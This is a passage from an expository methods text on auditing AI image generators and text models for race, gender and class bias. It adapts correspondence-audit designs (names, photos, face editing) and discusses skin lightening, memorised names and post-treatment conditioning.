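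A model may also fail to connect the name with the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three text models with 14.8 million prompts. Imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The prompts signalled the user's group in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a real person from that group, or, for race only, rewriting in African American English.

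They also asked the models to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. For users with a Black cue, two of the models answered "Black" this often:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the name list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

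The third model, OLMo-2, treated nearly everyone without an explicit label as white. Gaddis's respondents, by contrast, recognised three-quarters of Black first names without a surname. The name lists and questions differed, but the gap is large enough to caution researchers against assuming that a model will interpret names from a human study as people do.

The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender. A single cue gave the opposite direction from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Names rarely did this, and never for gender, but they also tended to show little average difference between Black and white users.

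Three lists with few names in common produced nearly identical patterns of responses (correlations of about 0.99). Different kinds of cue for the same group produced less similar patterns, with an average correlation of only about 0.66. An auditor who gets the same result with new names has therefore learned that it holds for names, but little about whether it holds for race.

Tonneau and colleagues used a regression to compare the race that the model inferred with the race that the cue was meant to convey. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239 and intended race with a difference of $238, which was not statistically significant. The cues also varied in reading difficulty, which predicted the responses in all nine combinations.

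*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven text models. Average responses correlated strongly across cues, but the choice of cue could still change the findings about differences between groups. Explicit labels produced larger differences than subtler cues did.

Neither study tested an image generator. If a name has no effect on a portrait, the system may treat the groups alike, or it may not have associated the name with a group. An auditor can investigate which by adding a second realistic cue to the CV, such as membership of a Black students' association, and reporting the two results separately. That cue also has other associations, such as an interest in campus politics.

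### Names that belong to a particular face

An image generator can memorise a person's face if many of its training pictures are captioned with that person's name, a problem with no close equivalent in callback studies. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using the names of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from the world-famous to the obscure. The researchers paired each real name with a similar fictitious one, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster, and generated four pictures per name with each of four models from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux families.

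A memorised name should produce the same face again and again, while for an unfamiliar name the model makes up a new face each time. Alper and colleagues measured this by using face-recognition software to turn each picture into a list of numbers, eᵢ. With k pictures and an average of ē, the dispersion is

δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Low dispersion means that a name's faces are alike. The researchers combined dispersion with the similarity between a name's average face and those of other names to try to distinguish the real names from the altered ones. For Stable Diffusion XL's base model, the AUC was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the more famous half of the names, it was 0.95. For the least famous tenth, the four models' AUCs were between 0.41 and 0.56, so the generators treated obscure real people much like people who do not exist.

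The usual way of creating full names for fictitious applicants can produce a celebrity's name by accident. Gaddis's lists include the first names Denzel and Tyra and the surnames Washington and Banks, so an auditor who paired them at random could give a CV the name Denzel Washington or Tyra Banks. If the generator drew the actor Denzel Washington each time, every portrait would show the same Black man because the system had learned what he looks like, not because it had inferred anything from the name.

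Auditors should search for every full name before using it, and can also check its dispersion, which is how much the faces generated for that name vary. They should compare dispersion only within one generator, since some models draw similar faces for everyone. Dispersion alone explained 55% of the variation in how closely the pictures resembled the real person for the base Stable Diffusion XL model, but only 14% for the fastest Flux model. A name can produce a memorised face only if it reaches the image model, and it may not if a language model writes the description.

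### Why an association need not change a decision

An image generator might dress applicants with upper-class surnames in better suits without favouring them when asked to choose between applicants. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether such associations predict choices in eight text models, using Chilean surnames, some of which have strong links to the country's elite.

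The models were given only a surname and divided 100 points among possible levels of school or university prestige. They assigned 6 to 62 more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight models. Rare surnames without elite associations did not have the same effect, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference.

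The models then scored matched profiles, differing only in name, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, which Abdullah X had defined in advance as negligible. The other models showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but surnames had practically no effect on its decisions.

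Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), but eight data points are too few to rule out a real relationship. The profiles also contained evidence on four relevant qualities, which may have limited the surname's influence. A model given less evidence might rely on the surname more.

The two tasks also differ in whether the models could decline to judge. When they were free to answer that a surname was not enough to judge someone's status, four of them gave that answer every time. An image generator can't avoid the question in the same way, because a headshot has to show the applicant in some kind of clothing. Asking for a portrait is therefore closer to making the model divide the 100 points than to asking it for a hiring decision, and the portrait may reveal an association that the same system would not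 act on when comparing candidates.

### Crossing race with perceived class

An auditor who wants to separate race from class can vary both. The names below come from Gaddis's survey and are grouped by the education of the mothers who typically choose them. Each cell would contain several such names. The percentages are invented and show the share of portraits in which the applicant wears a jacket and tie.

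| | Lower-class names | Higher-class names |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | DaQuan: 50% | Jabari: 70% |
| White names | Irvin: 60% | Jake: 80% |

The names DaQuan and Jabari are closely matched on race but differ in mothers' education. In New York, about 92% of the children with each name have Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

To estimate the effect of race with class held constant, the auditor compares Black and white names within each column and averages the two differences:

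race contrast = ½ [(Jake − Jabari) + (Irvin − DaQuan)] = ½ (10 + 10) = 10 points

To estimate the effect of class, the auditor compares names within each row:

class contrast = ½ [(Jake − Irvin) + (Jabari − DaQuan)] = ½ (20 + 20) = 20 points

An audit with only the most recognisable names would tend to compare Jake with DaQuan, which gives a gap of 30 points. This gap is always the sum of the race and class contrasts, whatever the numbers in the table. Comparing Irvin with Jabari gives the race contrast minus the class contrast, here −10 points, which would make the generator appear to favour Black applicants. Both diagonal comparisons are valid estimates of the effect of replacing one name with another, but neither isolates the effect of race.

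Each group in an audit needs several names because any single name may have a quirk, such as a famous namesake or an unusual spelling. The number needed depends on how much the results vary from name to name. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven text models to choose between fictitious doctors, using four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. They also planned to test whether the particular name within a group made a difference. Black, Hispanic and South Asian names had a small advantage of 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points over white names, whereas most hiring audits find an advantage for white names. Because the study didn't vary the names by class, this advantage can't be attributed to ethnicity alone.

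In the crossed design, a difference in how often names are recognised as Black can look like an effect of class. Suppose a generator draws a jacket and tie 10 percentage points less often for anyone it classifies as Black, whatever their class. Suppose also that it recognises Black names as often as Gaddis's respondents did, and classifies everyone else as white. The observed racial gap would then be 9.2 points for lower-class names (10 × 0.918) and 6.0 points for higher-class names (10 × 0.595). The gap would shrink only because the generator classified fewer of the Black applicants with higher-class names as Black, but an auditor might conclude that a middle-class name protects Black applicants.

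Choosing names by how people perceive them, rather than by birth records, reduces this problem. Pretesting the names on the system under study is better still, because the audit's results depend on what that system associates with each name. The names should also match on perceived age, or the measured effect of race will include any effect of age.

A more basic objection is that choosing names to hold class constant can remove part of the effect the auditor set out to measure. Crabtree and colleagues point out that the race contrast captures the full effect of race only if perceiving someone as Black does not itself make the reader think of them as lower class. The objection leads to a wider dispute about whether race can be treated as a cause at all.

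### When the whole effect of a name is what matters

Employers respond to a name with all its associations, not only the race it signals. An applicant called Lakisha loses the interview whether the employer was thinking about her race, her parents' income or both. The total effect of the name is what matters to her, and an ordinary correspondence audit estimates it without assuming information equivalence. Crabtree and colleagues describe one reading of the class signal as a "feature, not a bug", because assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination works.

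The argument also applies to portraits. If a man called DaQuan uploads his CV and gets a picture of someone in a T-shirt, while Jake gets one in a suit, DaQuan has the same complaint whichever association with his name caused the difference. But a developer trying to fix the problem needs to know which association it was, because correcting for race might leave a class difference in place.

The total effect depends on which names the auditor chooses, and distinctive names are not typical. In Gaddis's New York data, only 18.9% of Black children had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Many of the most common names among Black children, such as Joshua and Ashley, were also common among white children. Gaddis also compares three audits from around the same time that examined degrees from for-profit colleges. One signalled race by combining ordinary or typically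 white first names with typically Black surnames, and it found no racial discrimination. Employers may not have recognised the applicants as Black. But many real Black applicants have names like that, and the effect of being called DaQuan is weak evidence of how employers treat their CVs.

An auditor who wants the total effect should therefore weight the names by how common they are among the people the audit is about. Suppose that, among people with the kinds of names in the table, 30% of Black people and 70% of white people have higher-class names. The average share of portraits with a jacket and tie would be 56% for Black names (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50) and 74% for white names (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). The total effect would be 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for race with class held constant and 30 for Jake against DaQuan.

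## When the varied cue is a photograph

In some countries, job applicants usually attach a photograph to their CV, and economists have varied these photos in much the same way as names. An auditor could also upload a photo to an image generator along with the CV. The generator would then have a face to copy instead of having to invent one, so the auditor would have to measure something different.

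### Photographs in hiring audits

Rooth (2009), in *Obesity, Attractiveness, and Differential Treatment in Hiring*, sent pairs of fictitious applications to employers in Sweden. The applicants in each pair were identical except that Rooth had altered one facial photo to make the person look obese. The altered photo lowered the callback rate by six percentage points for men and eight for women.

The hiring penalties for men and women shown as obese are similar in size, but Rooth found that attractiveness accounted for the men's penalty and obesity for the women's. Altering a photo to add weight can make the person look less attractive, which violates information equivalence, the requirement that the photo change only what viewers believe about the trait being tested.

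In *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves*, Weichselbaumer (2016) varied both the name and the photo. According to the German broadcaster DW's *Study: Muslim women face bias in German job market*, Weichselbaumer sent almost 1,500 applications for office jobs in German cities over one year. One version used the name Sandra Bauer and a photo of a brunette woman. A second used the same photo with the name Meryem Öztürk, and a third kept that name but showed her in a headscarf. Sandra Bauer received callbacks 18.8% of the time. Meryem Öztürk received them less often with the same photo, which isolates the effect of the name, and less often still with the headscarf, which isolates the effect of the scarf.

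The size of that last effect depends on the scarf. The one in the photo left the throat uncovered, which suggests the wearer is not especially strict. The research institute IZA, which published the paper, notes that employers would probably discriminate more against a more traditional style. A headscarf can show that an applicant is Muslim, that she follows a particular religious practice, or both. *Discrimination Unveiled* (Fernández-Reino, Di Stasio and Veit, 2023) compares veiled and unveiled Muslim women in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain because public opposition to Muslims can differ from opposition to their religious practices.

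Race is harder to vary in a photo than a headscarf. Photos of different people will also differ in attractiveness, expression, lighting and picture quality, any of which could outweigh the intended cue. In the averages from IZA World of Labor, less attractive applicants faced a larger penalty than ethnic minorities. The auditor can ask people to rate the photos beforehand and use several faces per group. But more faces will not help if, for example, all the photos of one group are darker or blurrier.

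### Editing one face

Another remedy is to start with one photo and change only the features that signal race or gender. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations. They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photo, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They instructed it to preserve the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age.

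The resulting 480 images do not include the original photos, so every image in a comparison has been edited. If only one photo in a pair were edited, a reader might react to signs of the editing.

Chen and colleagues checked what else had changed. The average difference between images made from the same photo was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits changed the face most but also affected the rest of the image. They had allowed hair and accessories to change when needed to make the image look natural. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of that photo.

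Face-only editing can also put a woman's face on a man's body. The gender gap in salary estimates was 11.2% when the edited face matched the gender of the original photo and 14.8% when it did not. The mismatch may therefore have enlarged a gap that existed without it.

A harder problem is that the image editor determines what, for example, the Latina version of a face looks like. If it makes people in one group appear younger or more attractive, a model's response to those changes will look like a response to race. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perceived age may have changed, and they limit their conclusions to this editing method. A different editor produced similar patterns in one of their tasks, but both editors could make the same unintended changes.

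They used the images to test five models that read both text and pictures. In one task, the models saw two versions of the same photo and chose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The models tended to choose men for income and women for directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the match-ups on income, but in only 3% of those on directions.

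These answers are weak evidence of how the models would treat applicants. The prompts told them to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgements reflected stereotypes. A model could therefore choose the white man because it had correctly predicted a common prejudice.

In a task closer to hiring, Chen and colleagues told the models to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary, given an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. They paired each portrait with 50 biographies for its occupation, making 24,000 combinations. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, but the direction and size of the effect depended on the model and the job. Racial gaps were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not white. In other occupations, the gaps were smaller and sometimes reversed.

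Chen and colleagues also compared their edited images with an earlier collection of ordinary photos, in which clothes and backgrounds varied freely. When Gemini guessed salaries, its answers differed more by gender with the ordinary photos. When it guessed education, its answers for Black people differed more from those for other groups with the edited images. Details such as clothes and background can therefore exaggerate or hide a gap between groups.

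### Adding a photo to the CV

*PopResume* tested the effect of adding a photo to a CV that already has a name. Four models scored images of the same CVs with and without a generated headshot, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated the gender gap in the scores and the direct effect of gender, which is the part of the gap that does not operate through the applicant's education, experience, name or address.

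In 8 of 20 comparisons, the direct effect was noticeably larger with photos. These are the estimates for accountants and auditors, where a positive number favours men:

| Model | Total gap, no photo | Total gap, photo | Direct effect, no photo | Direct effect, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.02 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
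| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.91 |

The direct effect grew substantially for Gemini, shrank for Qwen and changed direction for GPT-4o. The total gap is easier to interpret because the CVs were otherwise the same, so any change in it must come from the photos. It moved in favour of men for all four models, although the confidence intervals overlap for GPT-4o. The shifts are small, at most 0.36 points out of 100.

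The photos may also have conveyed more than gender. The prompts specified formal clothes and a white background, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not control hairstyle, glasses and other details. An automated check found that every photo showed the intended race and gender. Its age estimates differed from the intended ages by 6.56 years on average, though estimating age from faces is imprecise. If the generator made men look older than women of the same stated age, the models might have responded partly to apparent seniority.

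### When the generator receives the photo

An image generator that receives only a CV has to generate a skin tone for the applicant, but one that also receives a photo should preserve the skin tone shown. Applicants with darker skin should then get portraits with darker skin, so comparing the finished portraits across groups would be misleading. The auditor needs to measure how much each portrait differs from its source photo.

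Let T be a measurement of some trait, such as the lightness of the skin. For source photo i, the change is

Δᵢ = T(outputᵢ) − T(sourceᵢ)

and the difference between groups A and B is

D = average Δ in group A − average Δ in group B

If the generator preserves the trait, Δ is zero for everyone and so is D. If it lightens everyone equally, D is still zero, so an auditor should report the average change in each group as well as D. The measure works only for traits that the user did not ask to change. For a request for a business portrait, that includes the shape of the nose but excludes clothing.

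D cannot be interpreted causally in the same way as a callback gap, because nobody randomly assigned the faces to groups. One group's photos may be dimmer or lower in resolution, and the generator may be responding to those differences. Using edited versions of the same face, as Chen and colleagues did, would make the photos more alike.

Weichselbaumer's design offers another solution. An auditor could submit the same photo and CV under the names Emily and Lakisha, many times each. Because the source is identical, T(source) cancels out, and any systematic difference between the two sets of portraits is an effect of the name. This would show, for instance, whether a generator lightens the same woman's skin more when the CV gives her name as Emily.

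### Skin lightening in edited portraits

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, measured how three image editors changed source photos: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They took 84 portraits from a public collection of faces, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They wrote 20 instructions, none of which mentioned race or skin tone. Half asked for the person to appear in a particular occupation, such as a senior executive in formal business clothes, and the rest involved disability, ageing, poverty and similar subjects. They applied every instruction to every portrait with each editor, producing 5,040 images.

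Two AI models compared each image with its source and rated the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), where 3 meant no change. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the images showed lighter skin. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black source portraits, 54% for East Asian ones and 44% for white ones. On this measure, D is about 28 to 31 percentage points between the Indian or Black portraits and the white ones.

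Facial features sometimes changed too. The judges recorded an ambiguous or clear change of race in 14% of the images made from Indian portraits and 1% of those from white portraits. In one example, an editor depicted a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive but also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair.

The scoring method probably exaggerated how often skin became lighter. When the two judges differed by one point, Seo and colleagues averaged their scores and rounded halves up. So if one judge saw no change, the image counted as lighter when the other saw slight lightening, but as unchanged when the other saw slight darkening. This raises the lightening rate for every group and could affect the difference between groups. The researchers also told the judges the race of the person in the source portrait, which may have influenced the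 scores.

The skin-tone shift was only about a third as large in human ratings as in the AI judges' ratings. Thirty people rated 500 of the images, with three people per image. Their average skin-tone scores ranged from 3.18 to 3.22 across the three editors, while the AI judges' averages for the same images ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. The human scores also differed significantly by race (p < 0.001), so the racial difference does not depend entirely on the AI judges.

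Each racial group's 720 output images came from only 12 source portraits, and each editor used one fixed seed, so a few unusual photos could strongly affect a group's result. Seo and colleagues chose evenly lit portraits but did not match the lighting across groups or measure skin colour directly. If an editor gives everyone bright studio lighting, people in dimmer source photos will appear to lighten more. Seo and colleagues describe their percentages as diagnostic evidence, not as estimates of how often such changes happen in general use.

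In a separate test with 50 occupational prompts, 84% of FLUX.2-dev's images and 86% of Qwen-Image-Edit's matched the gender stereotype for the job. This is much weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the prompts were sentences such as "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." Here "he" refers to the lawyer, so an editor that draws a man may be following the text.

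### Identity and other unrequested changes

In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (August 2026), Nair, Pandit and Kerner found little difference by skin tone on two measures of editing quality. They tested six models on celebrity photos, making four successive edits to each photo, such as adding glasses, changing hair colour or turning the head. They evaluated about a million images. The skin-tone comparison used 517 photos of 68 people, whom the source data set classified only as light- or dark-skinned.

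Nair and colleagues used face-recognition software to compare each edited image with other photos of the same celebrity, to measure whether the person still looked the same. They counted a gap of more than three percentage points between groups as a prominent bias. Four of the six models stayed below this threshold for skin tone in every test. FLUX.1-dev exceeded it in all four tests, with dark-skinned people losing more of their likeness. Qwen-Edit exceeded it in two. Most models made the requested edits about equally well for both groups.

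These findings are compatible with those of Seo and colleagues, because Nair and colleagues did not measure skin lightening. Face-recognition software is designed to recognise people in different lighting, so it may still match a face after an editor has lightened the skin. Testing on celebrities could also overstate how well the editors would preserve job applicants' faces, because an editor may have learned a famous face in training, much as some generators draw a memorised face for a famous name.

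Nair and colleagues did find a large difference between groups in how often models made unrequested changes to hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position. Dark-skinned men had the highest rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test. When the instructions concerned hair, SeedEdit 3.0 made about 33 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 17 for light-skinned men. Most models also made more unrequested changes to older faces.

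Some of the apparent changes may be measurement errors. An AI model labelled each person's hair type before and after every edit. When human annotators considered hair neither straight nor curly, as with a buzz cut, the model's label matched theirs in only 2 of 96 cases. It could have labelled the same buzz cut curly before an edit and straight afterwards. If the dark-skinned men in the photos had very short hair more often than others, such errors would inflate their measured rate of unrequested changes.

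### Room to lighten

A dark face can become much lighter, while a very pale one has little room to do so. The racial difference that Seo and colleagues found might therefore come from a rule that treats every face the same way. Suppose an editor moves everyone's skin a fifth of the way towards one pale tone. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, let the source skin have lightness L and the pale tone have lightness 75:

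Δ = 0.2 × (75 − L)

A face that starts at a lightness of 35 becomes 8 points lighter, and a face that starts at 65 becomes 2 points lighter. The editor lightens the darker face by 6 points more, even though it doesn't use race.

The published results do not settle whether this happened. The judges saw lightening in 44% of the images made from white portraits, which means many of those faces had some room to lighten, though they may have had less than the others.

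The limit on how much lighter white people's skin can get does not easily explain the changes in facial features, because an editor could alter a white person's nose, eyes or hair as easily as an Indian person's. No editor changed the apparent race of white people in more than 1.7% of images, while the rate for Indian people ranged from 8.8% to 18.5%. This suggests a drift towards white features as well as lighter skin. The two effects are not fully separate, because the judges knew each person's original race and lighter skin alone may have led them to report a change of race.

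Seo and colleagues also tried adding a description of the person's skin, face and hair to the instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, they report that this reduced the skin-tone score by 0.72 points for Black portraits, 0.68 for Indian portraits and 0.03 for white ones. Dark faces had as much room to lighten as before, so the editor evidently did not have to lighten them so much. But the descriptions also reduced the success of the requested edits by 0.43 points on average, and an editor that changes less overall will usually change skin less.

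The reported reductions also need checking. For race change, they average 0.87 points across the seven groups. But FLUX.2-dev's average score before the descriptions was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so if the groups were roughly equal in size, the average could have fallen by at most 0.62. The same table contains the skin-tone results.

A direct test would measure skin lightness from the pixels and compare people who start with similar skin tones:

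Δᵢ = a + bLᵢ + cGᵢ + eᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the lightness of the source skin, Gᵢ is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, and eᵢ is the remaining variation. The coefficient b measures how the change depends on the starting tone, and c is the difference in that change between Black and white people who start equally light. The test needs source photos taken in similar lighting, in which the two groups' skin tones overlap.

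If c were close to zero, starting skin tone would account for the racial difference. The editor would still fail darker-skinned applicants more, since in the example their portraits move four times as far from their real skin tone. An editor that preserved skin tone would not lighten either applicant, however much room there was to do so.

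## Separating the cue from the traits the model invents

In a correspondence audit, the name signals the applicant's race, and the auditor records whether the employer calls back. An image generator instead produces a portrait, which itself conveys race. If it draws a Black woman for Lakisha and a white woman for Emily, the portraits differ in the attribute that the auditor used the names to signal. An employer who associates the names with different races but treats the applicants alike produces no callback gap, whereas a generator that has learned the same associations will usually produce two visibly different sets of portraits, even if it depicts the applicants equally well in every other way.

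An auditor therefore has to separate differences that show the generator recognised the name from differences in how it then portrayed the applicant.

### Three kinds of trait

The depicted group is the race or gender that viewers or a classifier assign to the person in the portrait. A difference in depicted group between the arms mainly shows that the cue worked. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked their cue separately, with a survey. In a portrait audit, the same picture is the evidence both for whether the generator connected the name with a group and for whether it treated the applicant differently.

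Some traits, such as skin shade and hair texture, are closely tied to the depicted group. A generator will usually give a Black woman darker skin than a white woman, so comparing average skin tone between the arms mostly repeats the comparison of depicted groups. The variety within one arm is more informative. Real Black women differ widely in skin tone and hair, so a generator that gives every woman named Lakisha the same shade and hairstyle is stereotyping, even if it gets the race right.

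There is no direct reason for the name to change the remaining traits, which include build, dress, facial expression and setting. If Lakisha gets a T-shirt and Emily gets a blazer, the generator has added a difference that neither race nor gender requires. Image models vary such traits systematically even when the prompt contains no name. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, generated over 16,000 images on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and found significant disparities in body type as well as in gender, race and age.

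Some traits fit more than one category. Braids are partly hair and partly style, and a headscarf is clothing that can also mark a religious group. An auditor should decide how to classify each trait before seeing any portraits, because afterwards they could easily choose the classification that produces or removes a gap.

### Age, and the women ChatGPT made younger

Age is harder to classify. If a CV has no dates, it is reasonable for a generator to draw a somewhat older woman for Dorothy than for Madison, because the names carry an age signal, much as Lakisha carries a racial one. But CVs usually include dates. If both applicants finished university in 2019, that date is much better evidence of their ages than their names are, and a generator that still makes Dorothy 60 is giving her name too much weight. When a CV has dates, age therefore belongs with dress and build, as a trait the name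 should hardly affect.

Gender can also change the age a model invents, even when the names suggest the same generation. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write CVs for named applicants in 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, matched as closely as possible on popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age group. They requested 20 CVs for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total.

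The women on these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. CVs that ChatGPT wrote without a name fell in between. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

Online media are a more likely source of this age difference than the US workforce, since census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women were younger than men, or looked younger, in every large collection of online pictures they examined. In photographs of celebrities from IMDb, the difference was 6.5 years. They did not test an image generator, but generators learn from pictures like these and could easily pick up the same pattern.

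In a second stage, ChatGPT scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher than younger ones, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The differences were small, with all predicted scores in the mid-90s.

The researchers assigned the names in the first stage, so the 1.6-year difference is an effect of gendered names. The second stage is weaker evidence because ChatGPT generated the ages itself. When it made an applicant older, it probably also gave them a more senior career, and the score may reflect the career. To find out whether ChatGPT favours older men, a researcher would have to change only the age on a CV.

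Comparing young women with young men is also a problem because the name influenced which CVs ended up in the young group. The women and men in that group may therefore differ in other ways. An auditor has the same problem when comparing only portraits that show the same race.

### Paths from the name to the clothes

A name can affect whether the generator draws a blazer in two ways. On the indirect path, the generator draws Lakisha as Black and dresses Black women differently from white women. On the direct path, it dresses Lakisha differently from Emily even when it draws both as white, perhaps because it associates one name with a lower social class.

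Let G(n) be the group that the generator draws for name n, where n is again 1 for a white-sounding name and 0 for a Black-sounding one. Let Y(n, g) be 1 if the portrait would include a blazer given name n and depicted group g, and 0 otherwise. Then

total effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

The direct effect is the result of changing the name while keeping the group that the Black-sounding name would have produced. The indirect effect is the result of keeping the white-sounding name and changing only the group. The two add up to the total effect. Randomly assigning names is enough to estimate the total effect but not the other two, because they involve Y(1, G(0)), a portrait made with the white-sounding name that shows the group the Black-sounding name would have produced.

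Hiring research usually defines discrimination as the employer's direct response to a trait such as race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a diagram by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which race affects hiring in two ways. Earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the employer may respond to the applicant's race directly. Only the second, the direct path, is discrimination by this employer, so the researcher holds qualifications fixed.

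That reasoning does not carry over to portraits, where the variable in the middle of the diagram is race itself. Suppose a generator puts 70% of the white women it draws in blazers and 40% of the Black women, whatever their names. It draws a white woman in 90% of Emily's portraits and 10% of Lakisha's, and a Black woman in the rest. Emily then wears a blazer in 67% of her portraits (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40) and Lakisha in 43% of hers (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40).

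An auditor who compares only the portraits of white women will find blazers in 70% of them for both names. Among Black women, the figure is 40% for both. The 24-point gap between the names disappears within each group, and zero is the correct direct effect here. But the generator still shows Black women in blazers less often, and Lakisha's portraits still include fewer blazers overall.

### How matching on race can create a gap

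The depicted group is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the cue affects it. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing cases with the same value of such a variable generally has no causal interpretation unless the variable would have had the same value in both arms. Another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), warns that the comparison can even produce a direct effect where none exists, when something else influences both the post-treatment variable and the outcome.

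A portrait's setting could affect both the clothes and the race of the person shown. Suppose an auditor generates 200 portraits for each name, half in an office, where everyone wears a blazer, and half in a casual scene, where nobody does. The name affects race but not the scene or the clothes. The generator also tends to draw white people when the scene is an office. For Emily, it draws a white woman in all 100 offices and in 80 of the 100 casual scenes. For Lakisha, it draws a white woman in 60 offices and 20 casual scenes. All the other portraits show a Black woman.

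| Portraits with a blazer | Emily | Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 of 180 (56%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Black women | 0 of 20 (0%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| All portraits | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Changing the name never added or removed a blazer, but when portraits are compared within each race, the generator seems to give Lakisha a blazer more often, by 19 points among white women and 33 among Black women. This false gap arises because the name affects the race of the woman shown. Most of Lakisha's casual scenes show a Black woman, so the white women in her portraits are mainly in offices, where everyone wears a blazer. The generator does have a bias worth reporting, since most of the women it shows in offices are white, but that is not an effect of the name on clothes.

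The same mistake occurs in audits of people. In an audit described by Coppock (2019), election officials received emails asking about voter identification laws. They answered 70.5% of emails from senders with white, non-Latino names and 64.8% of emails from senders with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the answers were, which left out officials who did not answer. If the officials who reply only to white senders also tend to be curt, their emails will pull down the average friendliness towards white senders and hide a real difference. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates by selecting or dropping cases in this way. Discarding refused requests from a portrait audit would be another example of this mistake.

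In an experiment, Freeman and colleagues found that people were more likely to categorise someone as white in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. If an auditor's judges do the same, the race they record for each portrait will partly depend on dress, which is the outcome under study.

The simplest solution is to compare all the portraits in one arm with all those in the other. This gives the total effect of the cue and does not require anyone to sort the portraits by race.

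To measure the direct effect as well, an auditor can use fixed seeds if the system allows them. The generator then starts from the same noise with each name, whereas an employer can't read the same application for the first time twice. Suppose that in the office example the seed fixes the scene, and that every seed that gives Emily a Black face also gives Lakisha one. Then 80 of the 200 seeds produce a portrait of a white woman under both names, and 60 of those 80 portraits include a blazer under either name. The false gap disappears because the name doesn't affect which portraits are compared. But the result covers only runs where changing the name didn't change the depicted group, and it still depends on judges who aren't swayed by clothes.

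The auditor could also put the group in the prompt, asking for a portrait of "a Black woman" with each name in turn, and then for "a white woman". This resembles the separable effects approach, which splits a treatment into parts that act on different outcomes. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) lists it among the ways of dealing with post-treatment events. Here the label would determine the race, and the name could still affect the rest of the portrait. But in text models, Weeber and colleagues found larger group differences with explicit labels than with subtler cues, so the direct effect in labelled prompts may not match the one in ordinary CVs.

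### Can race be a cause?

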